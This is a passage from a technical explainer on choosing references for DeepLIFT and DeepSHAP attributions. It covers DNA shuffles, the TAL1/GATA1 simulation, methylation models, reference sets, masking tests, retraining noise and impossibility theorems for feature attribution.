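A random pair of letters is GA 6% of the time, so the unit's average output on random sequences is 0.06. The frequency reference gives 0, because 0.2 of a G and 0.3 of an A are not enough to switch the unit on. It therefore leaves out the chance matches that occur in real background DNA. It also produces the only approximation error in the table. When one position has its actual letter and the other still has its fractional reference value, the unit is partly on, which no pair of real letters can cause.

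The errors are tiny here, but a trained network has many layers and was never trained on fractional letters, so its response to them is hard to predict. NVIDIA's 2019 slides, *Understanding genome regulation with interpretable deep learning*, similarly warn that the blends of reference and input used by integrated gradients can make a network behave chaotically on one-hot DNA. The slides suggest this may be why integrated gradients sometimes does worse than gradient times input on DNA. DeepLIFT doesn't run the network on blends if its reference is a real sequence.

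### Shuffling the sequence

The easiest way to get a realistic reference is to shuffle the sequence being explained. A plain shuffle keeps the number of each letter and breaks up the motifs. But it also changes how often particular letters appear next to each other, which is far from random in real DNA. In vertebrate genomes, for example, C is followed by G much less often than the frequencies of C and G would suggest, so a plain shuffle usually contains too many CG pairs.

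A *dinucleotide shuffle* avoids this by keeping the count of every pair of neighbouring letters. It can turn GATAAG into GAATAG, since both contain GA, AT, TA, AA and AG once each. The shuffled sequence no longer contains GATAA, which the regulatory protein GATA1 recognises.

A single plain shuffle is not enough, because some positions keep their original letter and get no credit. With letter frequencies of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, this happens at about 26% of positions. Users therefore average over several shuffles, as DeepSHAP does over a background set. SHAP's *DeepExplainer Genomics Example* calls this a dynamic reference, because each explained sequence gets its own set of shuffles. The scores of two sequences are then measured against slightly different references. If a sequence is 10% A, 10% T, 40% C and 40% G, the A in the first example gets an average credit of 0.86 instead of 0.78.

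### The TAL1 and GATA1 simulation

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on artificial DNA, where they knew which letters mattered. They generated background sequences of 200 letters, drawing A, C, G and T independently with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. They then inserted up to three copies each of the motifs of two regulatory proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, at random positions that did not overlap. The copies varied in spelling, as real binding sites do. Equal numbers of sequences had both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1 and neither.

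Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers, an averaging layer and a fully connected layer on three yes-or-no tasks: whether GATA1 was present, whether TAL1 was present and whether both motifs were present. Their reference used the expected frequencies of the DNA letters at every position. To make the comparison fair, they used the same reference for integrated gradients and for the methods that multiply by the input.

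They then found the five best matches to each motif in every test sequence and added up the scores of the letters in each match. Good scores should have the following properties:

- TAL1 matches get high scores for the TAL1 task and low scores for the GATA1 task, and the reverse holds for GATA1 matches.
- Stronger matches get higher scores.
- Both motifs get high scores for the task that requires both, and higher ones when the other motif is also present.

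Gradient times input did poorly on the second property. Its scores jumped at a certain match strength and hardly rose beyond it, so some weak matches scored far too high. One was CAGTTG, which had appeared in a sequence by chance and resembled TAL1's CAGATG.

In the task that required both motifs, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less even though GATA1 was also present. Integrated gradients and gradient times input did the same. Rescale probably fails here because requiring two motifs resembles the minimum function, where it can also give one input no credit.

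RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, missed none of the strong TAL1 matches, but using it throughout the network made the scores noisier. The best combination was Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues think Rescale helps in the convolutional layers because the units there act as motif detectors, and Rescale suppresses noise from partial matches too weak to activate them. The two motifs can be far apart, so their signals presumably meet only after the averaging layer, where RevealCancel is needed to credit both.

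If a sequence contained several copies of the TAL1 motif, the copies shared the credit for its presence. A motif with duplicates can therefore score low even if the model uses it.

All these results compare rules under one reference. In an appendix, Shrikumar and colleagues also report results averaged over shuffled copies of each sequence, and they say that both references give sensible results. But the simulation is an easy case for the frequency reference because the background letters were independent and had exactly the reference's frequencies, and neither is true of genomic DNA. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, argue for more realistic test data and describe the behaviour of attribution methods on regulatory DNA as an active area of research.

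### Twenty dinucleotide shuffles

Recent studies mostly use dinucleotide shuffles, often 20 of them.

| Study | Method | References |
|---|---|---|
| Hu, Horlbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* | DeepLIFT | 20 dinucleotide shuffles |
| Krumwiede, Hollaus and colleagues (2026), in *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* | DeepLIFT/DeepSHAP | 20 dinucleotide shuffles |
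| Dixon-Luinenburg, Bajwa and colleagues (2026), in *Epigenetic conditioning improves sequence-based modeling of gene regulation* | integrated gradients | 20 dinucleotide shuffles |
| Rockenbach, Zanini and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* | expected gradients | 10 dinucleotide shuffles |

Krumwiede and colleagues give the usual reason for dinucleotide shuffling, that it disrupts motifs while keeping the dinucleotide composition. Neither they nor Hu and colleagues explain the number 20 where they describe the method, so it looks more like a convention than a measured requirement. Apart from Shrikumar and colleagues' appendix, direct comparisons of DeepLIFT references on one trained DNA model seem to be rare, so the case for dinucleotide shuffles rests mainly on the argument that they are realistic.

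Rockenbach and colleagues predicted the activity of plant genes from the DNA around them, with the protein-coding stretches masked by the placeholder N. They had to adapt the shuffle to this masking, so they shuffled only the unmasked stretches and left the masked ones in place. The masked positions therefore matched every reference and got exactly zero attribution. If N is coded as four zeros, as is common, an all-zero reference would be especially misleading for such a model, because it would look the same as a sequence that is protein-coding from end to end.

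### Motifs that appear by chance

A shuffle can also create a motif. At the simulation's letter frequencies, about 27% of random 200-letter sequences contain GATAA, so about five of 20 references would have it. A ten-letter motif would almost never appear.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if a sequence contains at least one GATAA and 0 otherwise. The input has one copy, and one of the references has a copy at a different position. Both outputs are 1, so the attributions for this reference sum to zero. The exact Shapley values are +0.5 for the input's motif and −0.5 for the input letters at the position of the reference's copy, only because those letters don't spell GATAA.

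Averaged over many references, the real motif's attribution would be about 0.86 instead of 1. The reduction correctly reflects the chance copies of the motif in background DNA. The negative attribution is spread thinly over the sequence, and with only 20 references, its exact location depends on which references happened to be sampled.

References are harder to choose for sequences packed with motifs. Krumwiede and colleagues studied a repetitive stretch of human DNA with 45 binding sites for the protein PU.1. A dinucleotide shuffle of this stretch keeps all the letter pairs that make up those sites, so it probably recreates some of the sites more often than a shuffle of ordinary DNA would. The references would then contain some of the binding sites whose effect the scores are supposed to measure.

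### Composition gets no credit

Any property of the sequence that a shuffle preserves cannot contribute to the difference in output. For example, if a model adds 0.1 for every G or C, a sequence of 200 letters of which 120 are G or C has an output of 12. A reference with the frequencies above has an output of 8, so the credits add up to +4. Every shuffle of the sequence also has an output of 12, so with a shuffled reference the credits add up to 0.

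Averaged over plain shuffles, each G or C still gets +0.04 and each A or T gets −0.06, and these scores cancel exactly across the sequence. A reader who looks only at the total would conclude that the sequence has no effect, even though the model uses only its composition. The scores from shuffles and from fixed frequencies are both exact, but the total from shuffles includes only the contribution of letter order, while the total from fixed frequencies also includes that of composition. A dinucleotide shuffle removes more from the total than a plain shuffle, including any effect of the number of CG pairs.

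### When the model also reads methylation

A *CpG site* is a C directly followed by a G. Cells can attach a small chemical group to the C. This is called methylation, and it often goes with inactive DNA. Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues built a model that reads both the sequence and the methylation level at its CpG sites. They explained its predictions with integrated gradients and dinucleotide shuffles.

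The shuffles keep the number of CpG sites but move them, so the methylation data no longer fit the sequence. Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues concluded that the whole path from the reference to the input was unlike anything the model had been trained on. The methylation scores were noisy, with spikes that were probably spurious.

They therefore explained the two inputs separately. For the sequence, they shuffled the letters, estimated methylation at the new CpG sites from the existing values and recorded only the sequence scores. For methylation, they kept the sequence fixed and used a uniform methylation level of 0.95 as the reference, which represents inactive DNA for most regulatory elements. They describe the resulting methylation scores as clean and easy to interpret, but this doesn't show that they are accurate.

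This finding concerns integrated gradients, but the same separation should help DeepLIFT. Although DeepLIFT follows no path, it would still run the network on a shuffled sequence with methylation values in the wrong places and use that run to set every slope. The drawback for either method is that the two sets of scores explain different changes in output, so their sum does not generally equal the change in output from a shuffled, fully methylated reference to the input.

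### Comparison with mutating each letter

*In-silico mutagenesis* changes one letter of a sequence at a time and records how the network's prediction changes. Movva and colleagues describe a common version that scores each letter by the largest drop in the prediction among its three possible replacements. A 145-letter sequence requires 435 extra runs of the network.

Mutagenesis makes a different comparison from DeepLIFT, which limits its use as a check. In the first example, replacing the A lowers the output by 0.8, 1.0 or 1.4. Mutagenesis scores the A by the largest drop, 1.4, while DeepLIFT with the frequency reference gives it 0.78. If the weights for C and G were both 0.9, the mutagenesis score would still be 1.4, but the DeepLIFT score would fall to 0.46. The two methods can therefore rank positions differently even for a linear model, where DeepLIFT has no approximation error.

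The gap is wider when motifs are redundant, meaning that either of two neighbouring motifs is enough to activate a gene. As Movva and colleagues point out, in-silico mutagenesis then misses both motifs, just as deleting one input at a time failed in the saturated network. A shuffled reference usually lacks both, so the exact Shapley values give each motif half the credit. In-silico mutagenesis is still the right method for predicting the effect of a single mutation in a patient, because it computes exactly that.

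Krumwiede and colleagues used both methods, but on different networks, so their results can't be compared directly. The repetitive stretch they studied has seven nearly identical units of 192 letters. They got around this redundancy by making each of the 576 possible mutations in all seven units at once, which left no unmutated copy to compensate for the loss.

Laboratory data offer a more independent check. Movva and colleagues trained their network on a *reporter assay*, an experiment that measures how strongly each of many thousands of DNA fragments activates a gene. They used DeepLIFT with dinucleotide shuffles as the reference throughout. Letters with strong scores, positive or negative, were more likely to lie in known or predicted binding sites, and in one highly active sequence the scores picked out all three sites. This supports using DeepLIFT to find regulatory letters, but it doesn't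 show that shuffles work better than another reference, and the sites came from a computer model based on other experiments. The network's predictions also correlated only moderately with the measurements (0.28 on the best of four tasks, where repeated measurements correlated at about 0.40 on average), so even exact scores would explain the network's predictions better than the DNA's actual effect on the gene.

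Hu and colleagues scrambled the binding sites of the protein CTCF in their model's input and compared the predicted changes in protein binding along the DNA with those measured in cells that had lost CTCF. The correlation was 0.93 for the average pattern but had a median of 0.66 at individual sites. The test didn't involve DeepLIFT scores, but it provides a measured effect for a known group of letters. The sum of those letters' DeepLIFT scores under different references could be compared with that effect.

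## Choosing, testing and reporting a reference

A shuffled DNA sequence can be realistic but still the wrong reference for a reader who wants to know about letter composition. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" There are at least four competing answers: an input on which the model is neutral, the whole population, a matched subgroup, or cases at a decision threshold. Hentschel (2026) argues for another in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, a set of real cases whose outputs are all close to the model's average output.

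The options are easy to compare on one of Hentschel's test models, $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where both features follow independent standard normal distributions, so the average output is 2. Suppose outputs above 4 trigger a decision. The table lists the credits for the output of 5 at the input (−1, 1). The two features' effects add up and all the credits are exact, so the rows differ only in what the input is compared with.

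| Reference | Average output | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average input, (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Constructed neutral point, (1.62, 1.62) | 2 | 3.62 | −0.62 |
| Whole population | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cases with outputs near 2 | 2 | 2.45 | 0.55 |
| Subgroup with negative $x_1$ | 3.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Cases with outputs near 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Three of the references have the same average output, so the credits sum to 3 for each of them, but the individual credits differ. The output at the reference therefore doesn't determine the individual credits.

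### The case for and against each answer

A single neutral input takes the least computation, because it needs only one comparison and no sampling, and a reader can look at it. But many inputs are equally neutral, and the choice among them is arbitrary. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* constructs a single reference on the decision boundary, and Hentschel objects that such a point may not resemble any real case. The constructed point here gives $x_2$ negative credit only because its own $x_2$ is unusually high. The average input is realistic here, but it isn't neutral. In Hentschel's network for small images of digits, the logits for the average image were 0.83 standardised units from the average logits, and those for a black image were 2.13 units away.

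The whole population has a familiar meaning, since the scores say how a case differs from the cases the model usually sees. The user also doesn't have to decide who is comparable. However, an average output of 2 can come from cases far above and far below 2, and many of them may be irrelevant. Chen and colleagues point out that an epidemiologist is unlikely to compare a 74-year-old man with the general population. A random sample of the population also adds noise. In the digit example, two random sets of 100 images agreed on about 92% of the ten most important pixels. (Hentschel appears to have used Kernel SHAP, so DeepSHAP's figure could be different.)

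Hentschel proposes a reference set that keeps the population's average output but includes only cases whose own outputs are close to it. The software takes a fixed number of these cases, then shifts the selection until their mean output is as close to the average as possible. For the digits, the distance to the average logits was 0.16, compared with 0.27 for a random sample of the same size.

The same model and data always produce the same reference set, so there is no sampling noise, but a random sample can also be saved and reused. Repeatable scores can still depend on which cases happened to be in the data. Retraining the model also changes which cases are near its average output, so explanations of two versions would use different references. If a classifier is confident about nearly every case, the few near its average output may be unusual. Hentschel acknowledges that sparse data can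 force a wider selection, and that mixtures of the input with these references can still be unrealistic.

A matched subgroup is the natural choice when the reader already has a peer group in mind, such as other men of the same age. But matching on sex gives sex an attribution of exactly zero, even if the model adds a fixed penalty for every woman. An auditor checking the model for sex discrimination would need a reference group that includes both sexes.

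Cases at the decision boundary suit someone who asks why a bank refused a loan instead of granting it. The credits then add up to the distance from the threshold. For two classes, Hentschel gives each case a weight of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{s(x)^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where $s(x)$ is the classifier's score, which is zero at the boundary, and $h$ sets how close a case must be to count. Current SHAP software expects equally weighted references, so in practice one would use the cases nearest the boundary. With more than two classes, there is a separate boundary for each pair. "Why a five and not a nine?" needs different references from "why a five and not a four?"

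Using boundary cases as the reference can hide a feature the model relies on heavily. In the table, $x_1$ gets most of the credit against the population but less than $x_2$ against cases near 4, because most of those cases also have a low $x_1$. An applicant could misread this as evidence that $x_1$ hardly matters.

It is sensible to finish the sentence "the output is higher than it is for ..." before computing any scores. If two endings are useful to the reader, reporting both sets of scores is better than looking for a compromise.

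### Why masking tests can't settle the choice

The usual test for comparing references masks the highest-scoring features and measures how far the output falls, on the assumption that better scores identify the features whose removal matters most. This test cannot provide an independent basis for choosing a reference, because masking a feature means replacing it with some other value, which is itself a reference.

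Chen and colleagues' mortality test, for example, replaced feature values with older men's averages, which favoured the scores computed with older men as the reference. A linear model with two features shows why. In this model, the log-odds of death rise by 0.08 per year of age and by 0.03 per unit of blood pressure. The example is a man of 70 with a blood pressure of 160. The average age and blood pressure are 50 and 125 for everyone, and 68 and 140 for older men.

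| Scores computed against | Credit for age | Credit for blood pressure | Fall after masking the top feature with older men's average | Fall after masking it with everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.60 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 1.60 |
| Older men | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.05 |

Each set of scores does best when the test replaces features with the averages used to compute those scores. This always happens in a linear model, because replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the feature's score against the reference $r$, so no other ranking can produce a larger fall. In a nonlinear network this advantage isn't guaranteed, but there is still no neutral choice of replacement values.

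Chen and colleagues wanted to test whether the scores showed which features matter for older men relative to other older men. Filling in older men's averages matches that question, and they didn't present the test as neutral. It could still have failed, for example if DeepSHAP's approximation had been poor enough to put the features in the wrong order. The result supports using the subgroup as the reference for that question, but it doesn't show whether the question is the right one to ask.

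Masking is more useful for comparing methods that share a reference, because the reference then can't explain the differences between them. Chen and colleagues compared methods this way on a model that recognises handwritten zeros by passing features from a neural network to a set of decision trees. They used the same 100 random images as the background set for every method and filled masked pixels with the average of those images. DeepSHAP did about as well as IME, which samples Shapley values, and better than Kernel SHAP and LIME. It was also about ten times faster than the other methods.

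### Separating the three effects

A better set of checks changes one thing at a time.

| What to change | What to keep fixed | What can move the scores |
|---|---|---|
| The reference | network, rule, explained input | the comparison and the approximation error |
| DeepLIFT to exact or sampled Shapley values | network, explained input, reference | approximation error, plus noise if the Shapley values are sampled |
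| The random draw of the background set | network, rule, explained input, population, set size | sampling noise |
| The trained network | data, architecture, explained input, reference | a different learned function and a different approximation error |

The first check alone can mislead, because a change in approximation error can offset a change in the exact credits. For example, in the minimum network at (3, 2), the references (0, 0) and (4, 0) give the same Rescale scores but different exact credits. Someone who tried only these two references would wrongly conclude that the reference doesn't matter.

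When there are many features, a useful check is to group them, for instance into patches of an image, and compute exact Shapley values for the groups. But a group's Shapley value is generally not the sum of its members' values. In the earlier product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, chaining gave credits of (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) instead of 1/3 each. If we treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ as one group, the exact values are 1/2 for the group and 1/2 for $x_3$. The chained scores, summed within the group, match these values, so they pass the check even though all three individual scores are wrong.

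Sampling random orders of the individual features avoids this problem. Adding up the estimates within each patch then gives a fair comparison with the summed DeepLIFT scores. Sampling should continue until the sampling noise is clearly smaller than the disagreement being measured.

For DeepSHAP, the third check is to draw several new background sets of the same size and measure the spread of each feature's score. If two features swap ranks between draws, the explanation shouldn't place one above the other. A small spread shows only that the scores depend little on which samples were drawn.

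### Retraining the network

Retraining the network can also change the scores, even if the reference stays the same. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so repeating it produces a different network, usually with similar accuracy. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured how much this changes attribution maps. They trained 30 copies of each of three image networks on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, and computed attribution maps for the same images with every copy.

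For each image, they computed the average map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel's score across the copies. Their signal-to-noise ratio divides the overall size of one by that of the other:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}.$$

A ratio below 1 means the variation between copies is larger than the pattern they share. The table gives the range of average ratios across the six combinations of network and dataset.

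| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 0.82 | 3.17 |

DeepLIFT stayed below 1 in all six cases. Only Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a network's late layers, exceeded 1. Woerl and colleagues don't specify the version of SHAP in their main text, so the SHAP row can't be read as a result for DeepSHAP. A low ratio could come from harmless pixel-level variation, but they also found maps that highlighted different parts of the same object.

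They trace the variation to both sources of randomness. With the starting weights fixed, the ratio for plain gradients rose from 0.69 to 0.83, but the highlighted features still varied in location. In a separate test on small networks, wider layers raised the ratio, while extra depth and nonlinear functions lowered it.

Averaging the maps of $n$ networks reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. With 30 networks, the factor is about 5.5, which would raise DeepLIFT's lowest ratio from 0.45 to about 2.5. The average is useful to a researcher who wants to learn which features of the data matter, but not to a patient who wants to know why the hospital's one network flagged them.

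Woerl and colleagues caution that the variation doesn't mean the maps are wrong. Two networks may rely on different parts of a dog, in which case correct scores would also differ. But DeepLIFT can also give different scores to networks that compute the same function, so approximation error may have contributed to the variation. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, though computing exact Shapley values for each retrained copy would do so in a model with few features.

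### What the scores imply about small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two inferences people tend to make from attribution scores are unsafe, even when the reference suits the question, the scores are exact, and nothing is sampled. The first is that a higher income would raise the output further because income has a positive score. The second is that a feature is irrelevant because its score is zero.

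Two small networks with one input illustrate the problem:

$$f_{\text{up}}(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) - x, \qquad f_{\text{down}}(x) = x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

Both output 0 at the reference $x' = 0$ and at the input $x = 1$, so both give the feature a score of 0. Yet raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the first output by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. A positive score can also mislead, since for $3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ the score is +1 but the output falls as $x$ rises from 1.

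The theorem makes this general. It has four premises:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the references, as in summation-to-delta.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. (This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "linear".)
- **Room to vary.** The feature can take a continuous range of values around its actual value, and some of the references lie outside the small neighbourhood of interest.
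- **A rich class of models.** The possible models include ones that behave in any of the ways under test near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

Now take any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, and any procedure that decides between them using only the scores. Let its *specificity* be its worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is true, and its *sensitivity* the same for the second. Then

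$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. Like the example of the two small networks, the proof fixes the function's behaviour near the input, then changes the function further away until the score has any chosen value. Two models with opposite behaviour can therefore have the same score, and no procedure that uses only the score can tell them apart.

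Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to interventional SHAP and integrated gradients. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP don't always satisfy its premises. They are complete if every operation in the network has a suitable rule, but they can violate linearity because their scores depend on how a network computes its function. For example, RevealCancel gave $x_1$ a third of the credit in the earlier network that computes just $x_2$.

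This gap matters little, because the proof's argument also applies to DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues don't make this extension. The models in the proof are sums of one-feature functions, and a network can compute each function in its own branch. Summation-to-delta within each branch then fixes every DeepLIFT score, whichever rule one uses, and averaging those scores over references fixes the DeepSHAP scores. The premise about continuous values matters more in practice, because yes-or-no symptoms and DNA letters have too few possible values for the theorem to cover them directly.

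The theorem is about the worst case, so scores from a typical trained network may still be useful for this purpose. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They tested whether scores could be used to tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. On the simpler tabular data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a reference of zeros than with each feature's minimum, but was often close to guessing with either. The experiments didn't include DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP.

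None of this contradicts the Shapley value, which divides the difference from a reference among the features and doesn't predict the effect of small changes. But it limits the advice one can draw from the scores. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a reference that shares a loan applicant's age, so that the attribution goes to features the applicant can change, but the scores still don't show which change would help.

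Changing a feature and running the model again tests directly whether the output rises or falls. For one feature, a few dozen runs over a plausible range are usually enough. Testing combinations takes many more. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a reaction to 5% changes in ten features over 90% of the time without false alarms, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change.

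### What to report

Someone with the same model and input should be able to reproduce the scores and see what they compare. An adequate description can be short, as in this invented example:

> We explain the logit for death within fifteen years, using DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule in Captum (the version and settings are in the code). The background set is 1,000 men over 60, drawn at random from the training data, and we provide their row numbers. The average logit of the background set is −0.9 and the patient's is −0.4, so the scores add up to +0.5. Redrawing the background set ten times changed no score by more than 0.03.

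Researchers need to report the reference or background set, its size and how they chose it, the DeepLIFT rule, the output or layer explained, and the software version. "A zero baseline" is not specific enough, because zero may represent black, grey or an average patient, depending on the preprocessing. It also helps to give the output at the reference, so readers can see how large a difference the scores divide. Researchers who tried several references should report all of them, or at least explain how they picked one. Otherwise readers can't rule out that they kept the one that gave the most appealing explanation.

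The description should also include the result of any comparison with Shapley values, and the number of cases and features compared. Reporting that the scores passed the additivity check can't replace this comparison, because wrong scores can add up to the right total.

### When a slower method is worth the cost

Chen and colleagues note that their method, DeepSHAP, doesn't guarantee properties such as implementation invariance. They recommend it for debugging models and for finding scientific leads that deserve closer study, especially when the model or the number of features is very large. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest that it may be better to run a method with such guarantees to completion, or to use a model that people can interpret directly.

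Chen and colleagues make an exception for chains of models owned by different companies. A bank's model may use a credit score and a fraud score from two other firms, neither of which will share its model. With DeepSHAP, the bank can send each firm the attribution for its score, and the firm can divide that attribution among its own inputs. All three companies must use the same set of reference people. Chen and colleagues consider exact methods infeasible here, which is a good reason to use DeepSHAP but doesn't make its attributions more accurate. Refusing a loan is still a high-stakes decision, so the bank should at least tell the applicant that the explanation is approximate.

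Calculating exact Shapley values is slower than running DeepSHAP, but it is often the better choice for a single model. With 12 features and 100 references, it takes at most 409,600 runs per prediction, which a small network can finish quickly. With 20 features, the maximum rises to about 105 million, and sampling becomes the better option. A team could use DeepSHAP to screen thousands of predictions and keep the slower calculation for the few that someone contests or where two features have nearly equal scores.

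The extra computation removes only approximation error, so it can't make up for a reference group that is wrong for the question.
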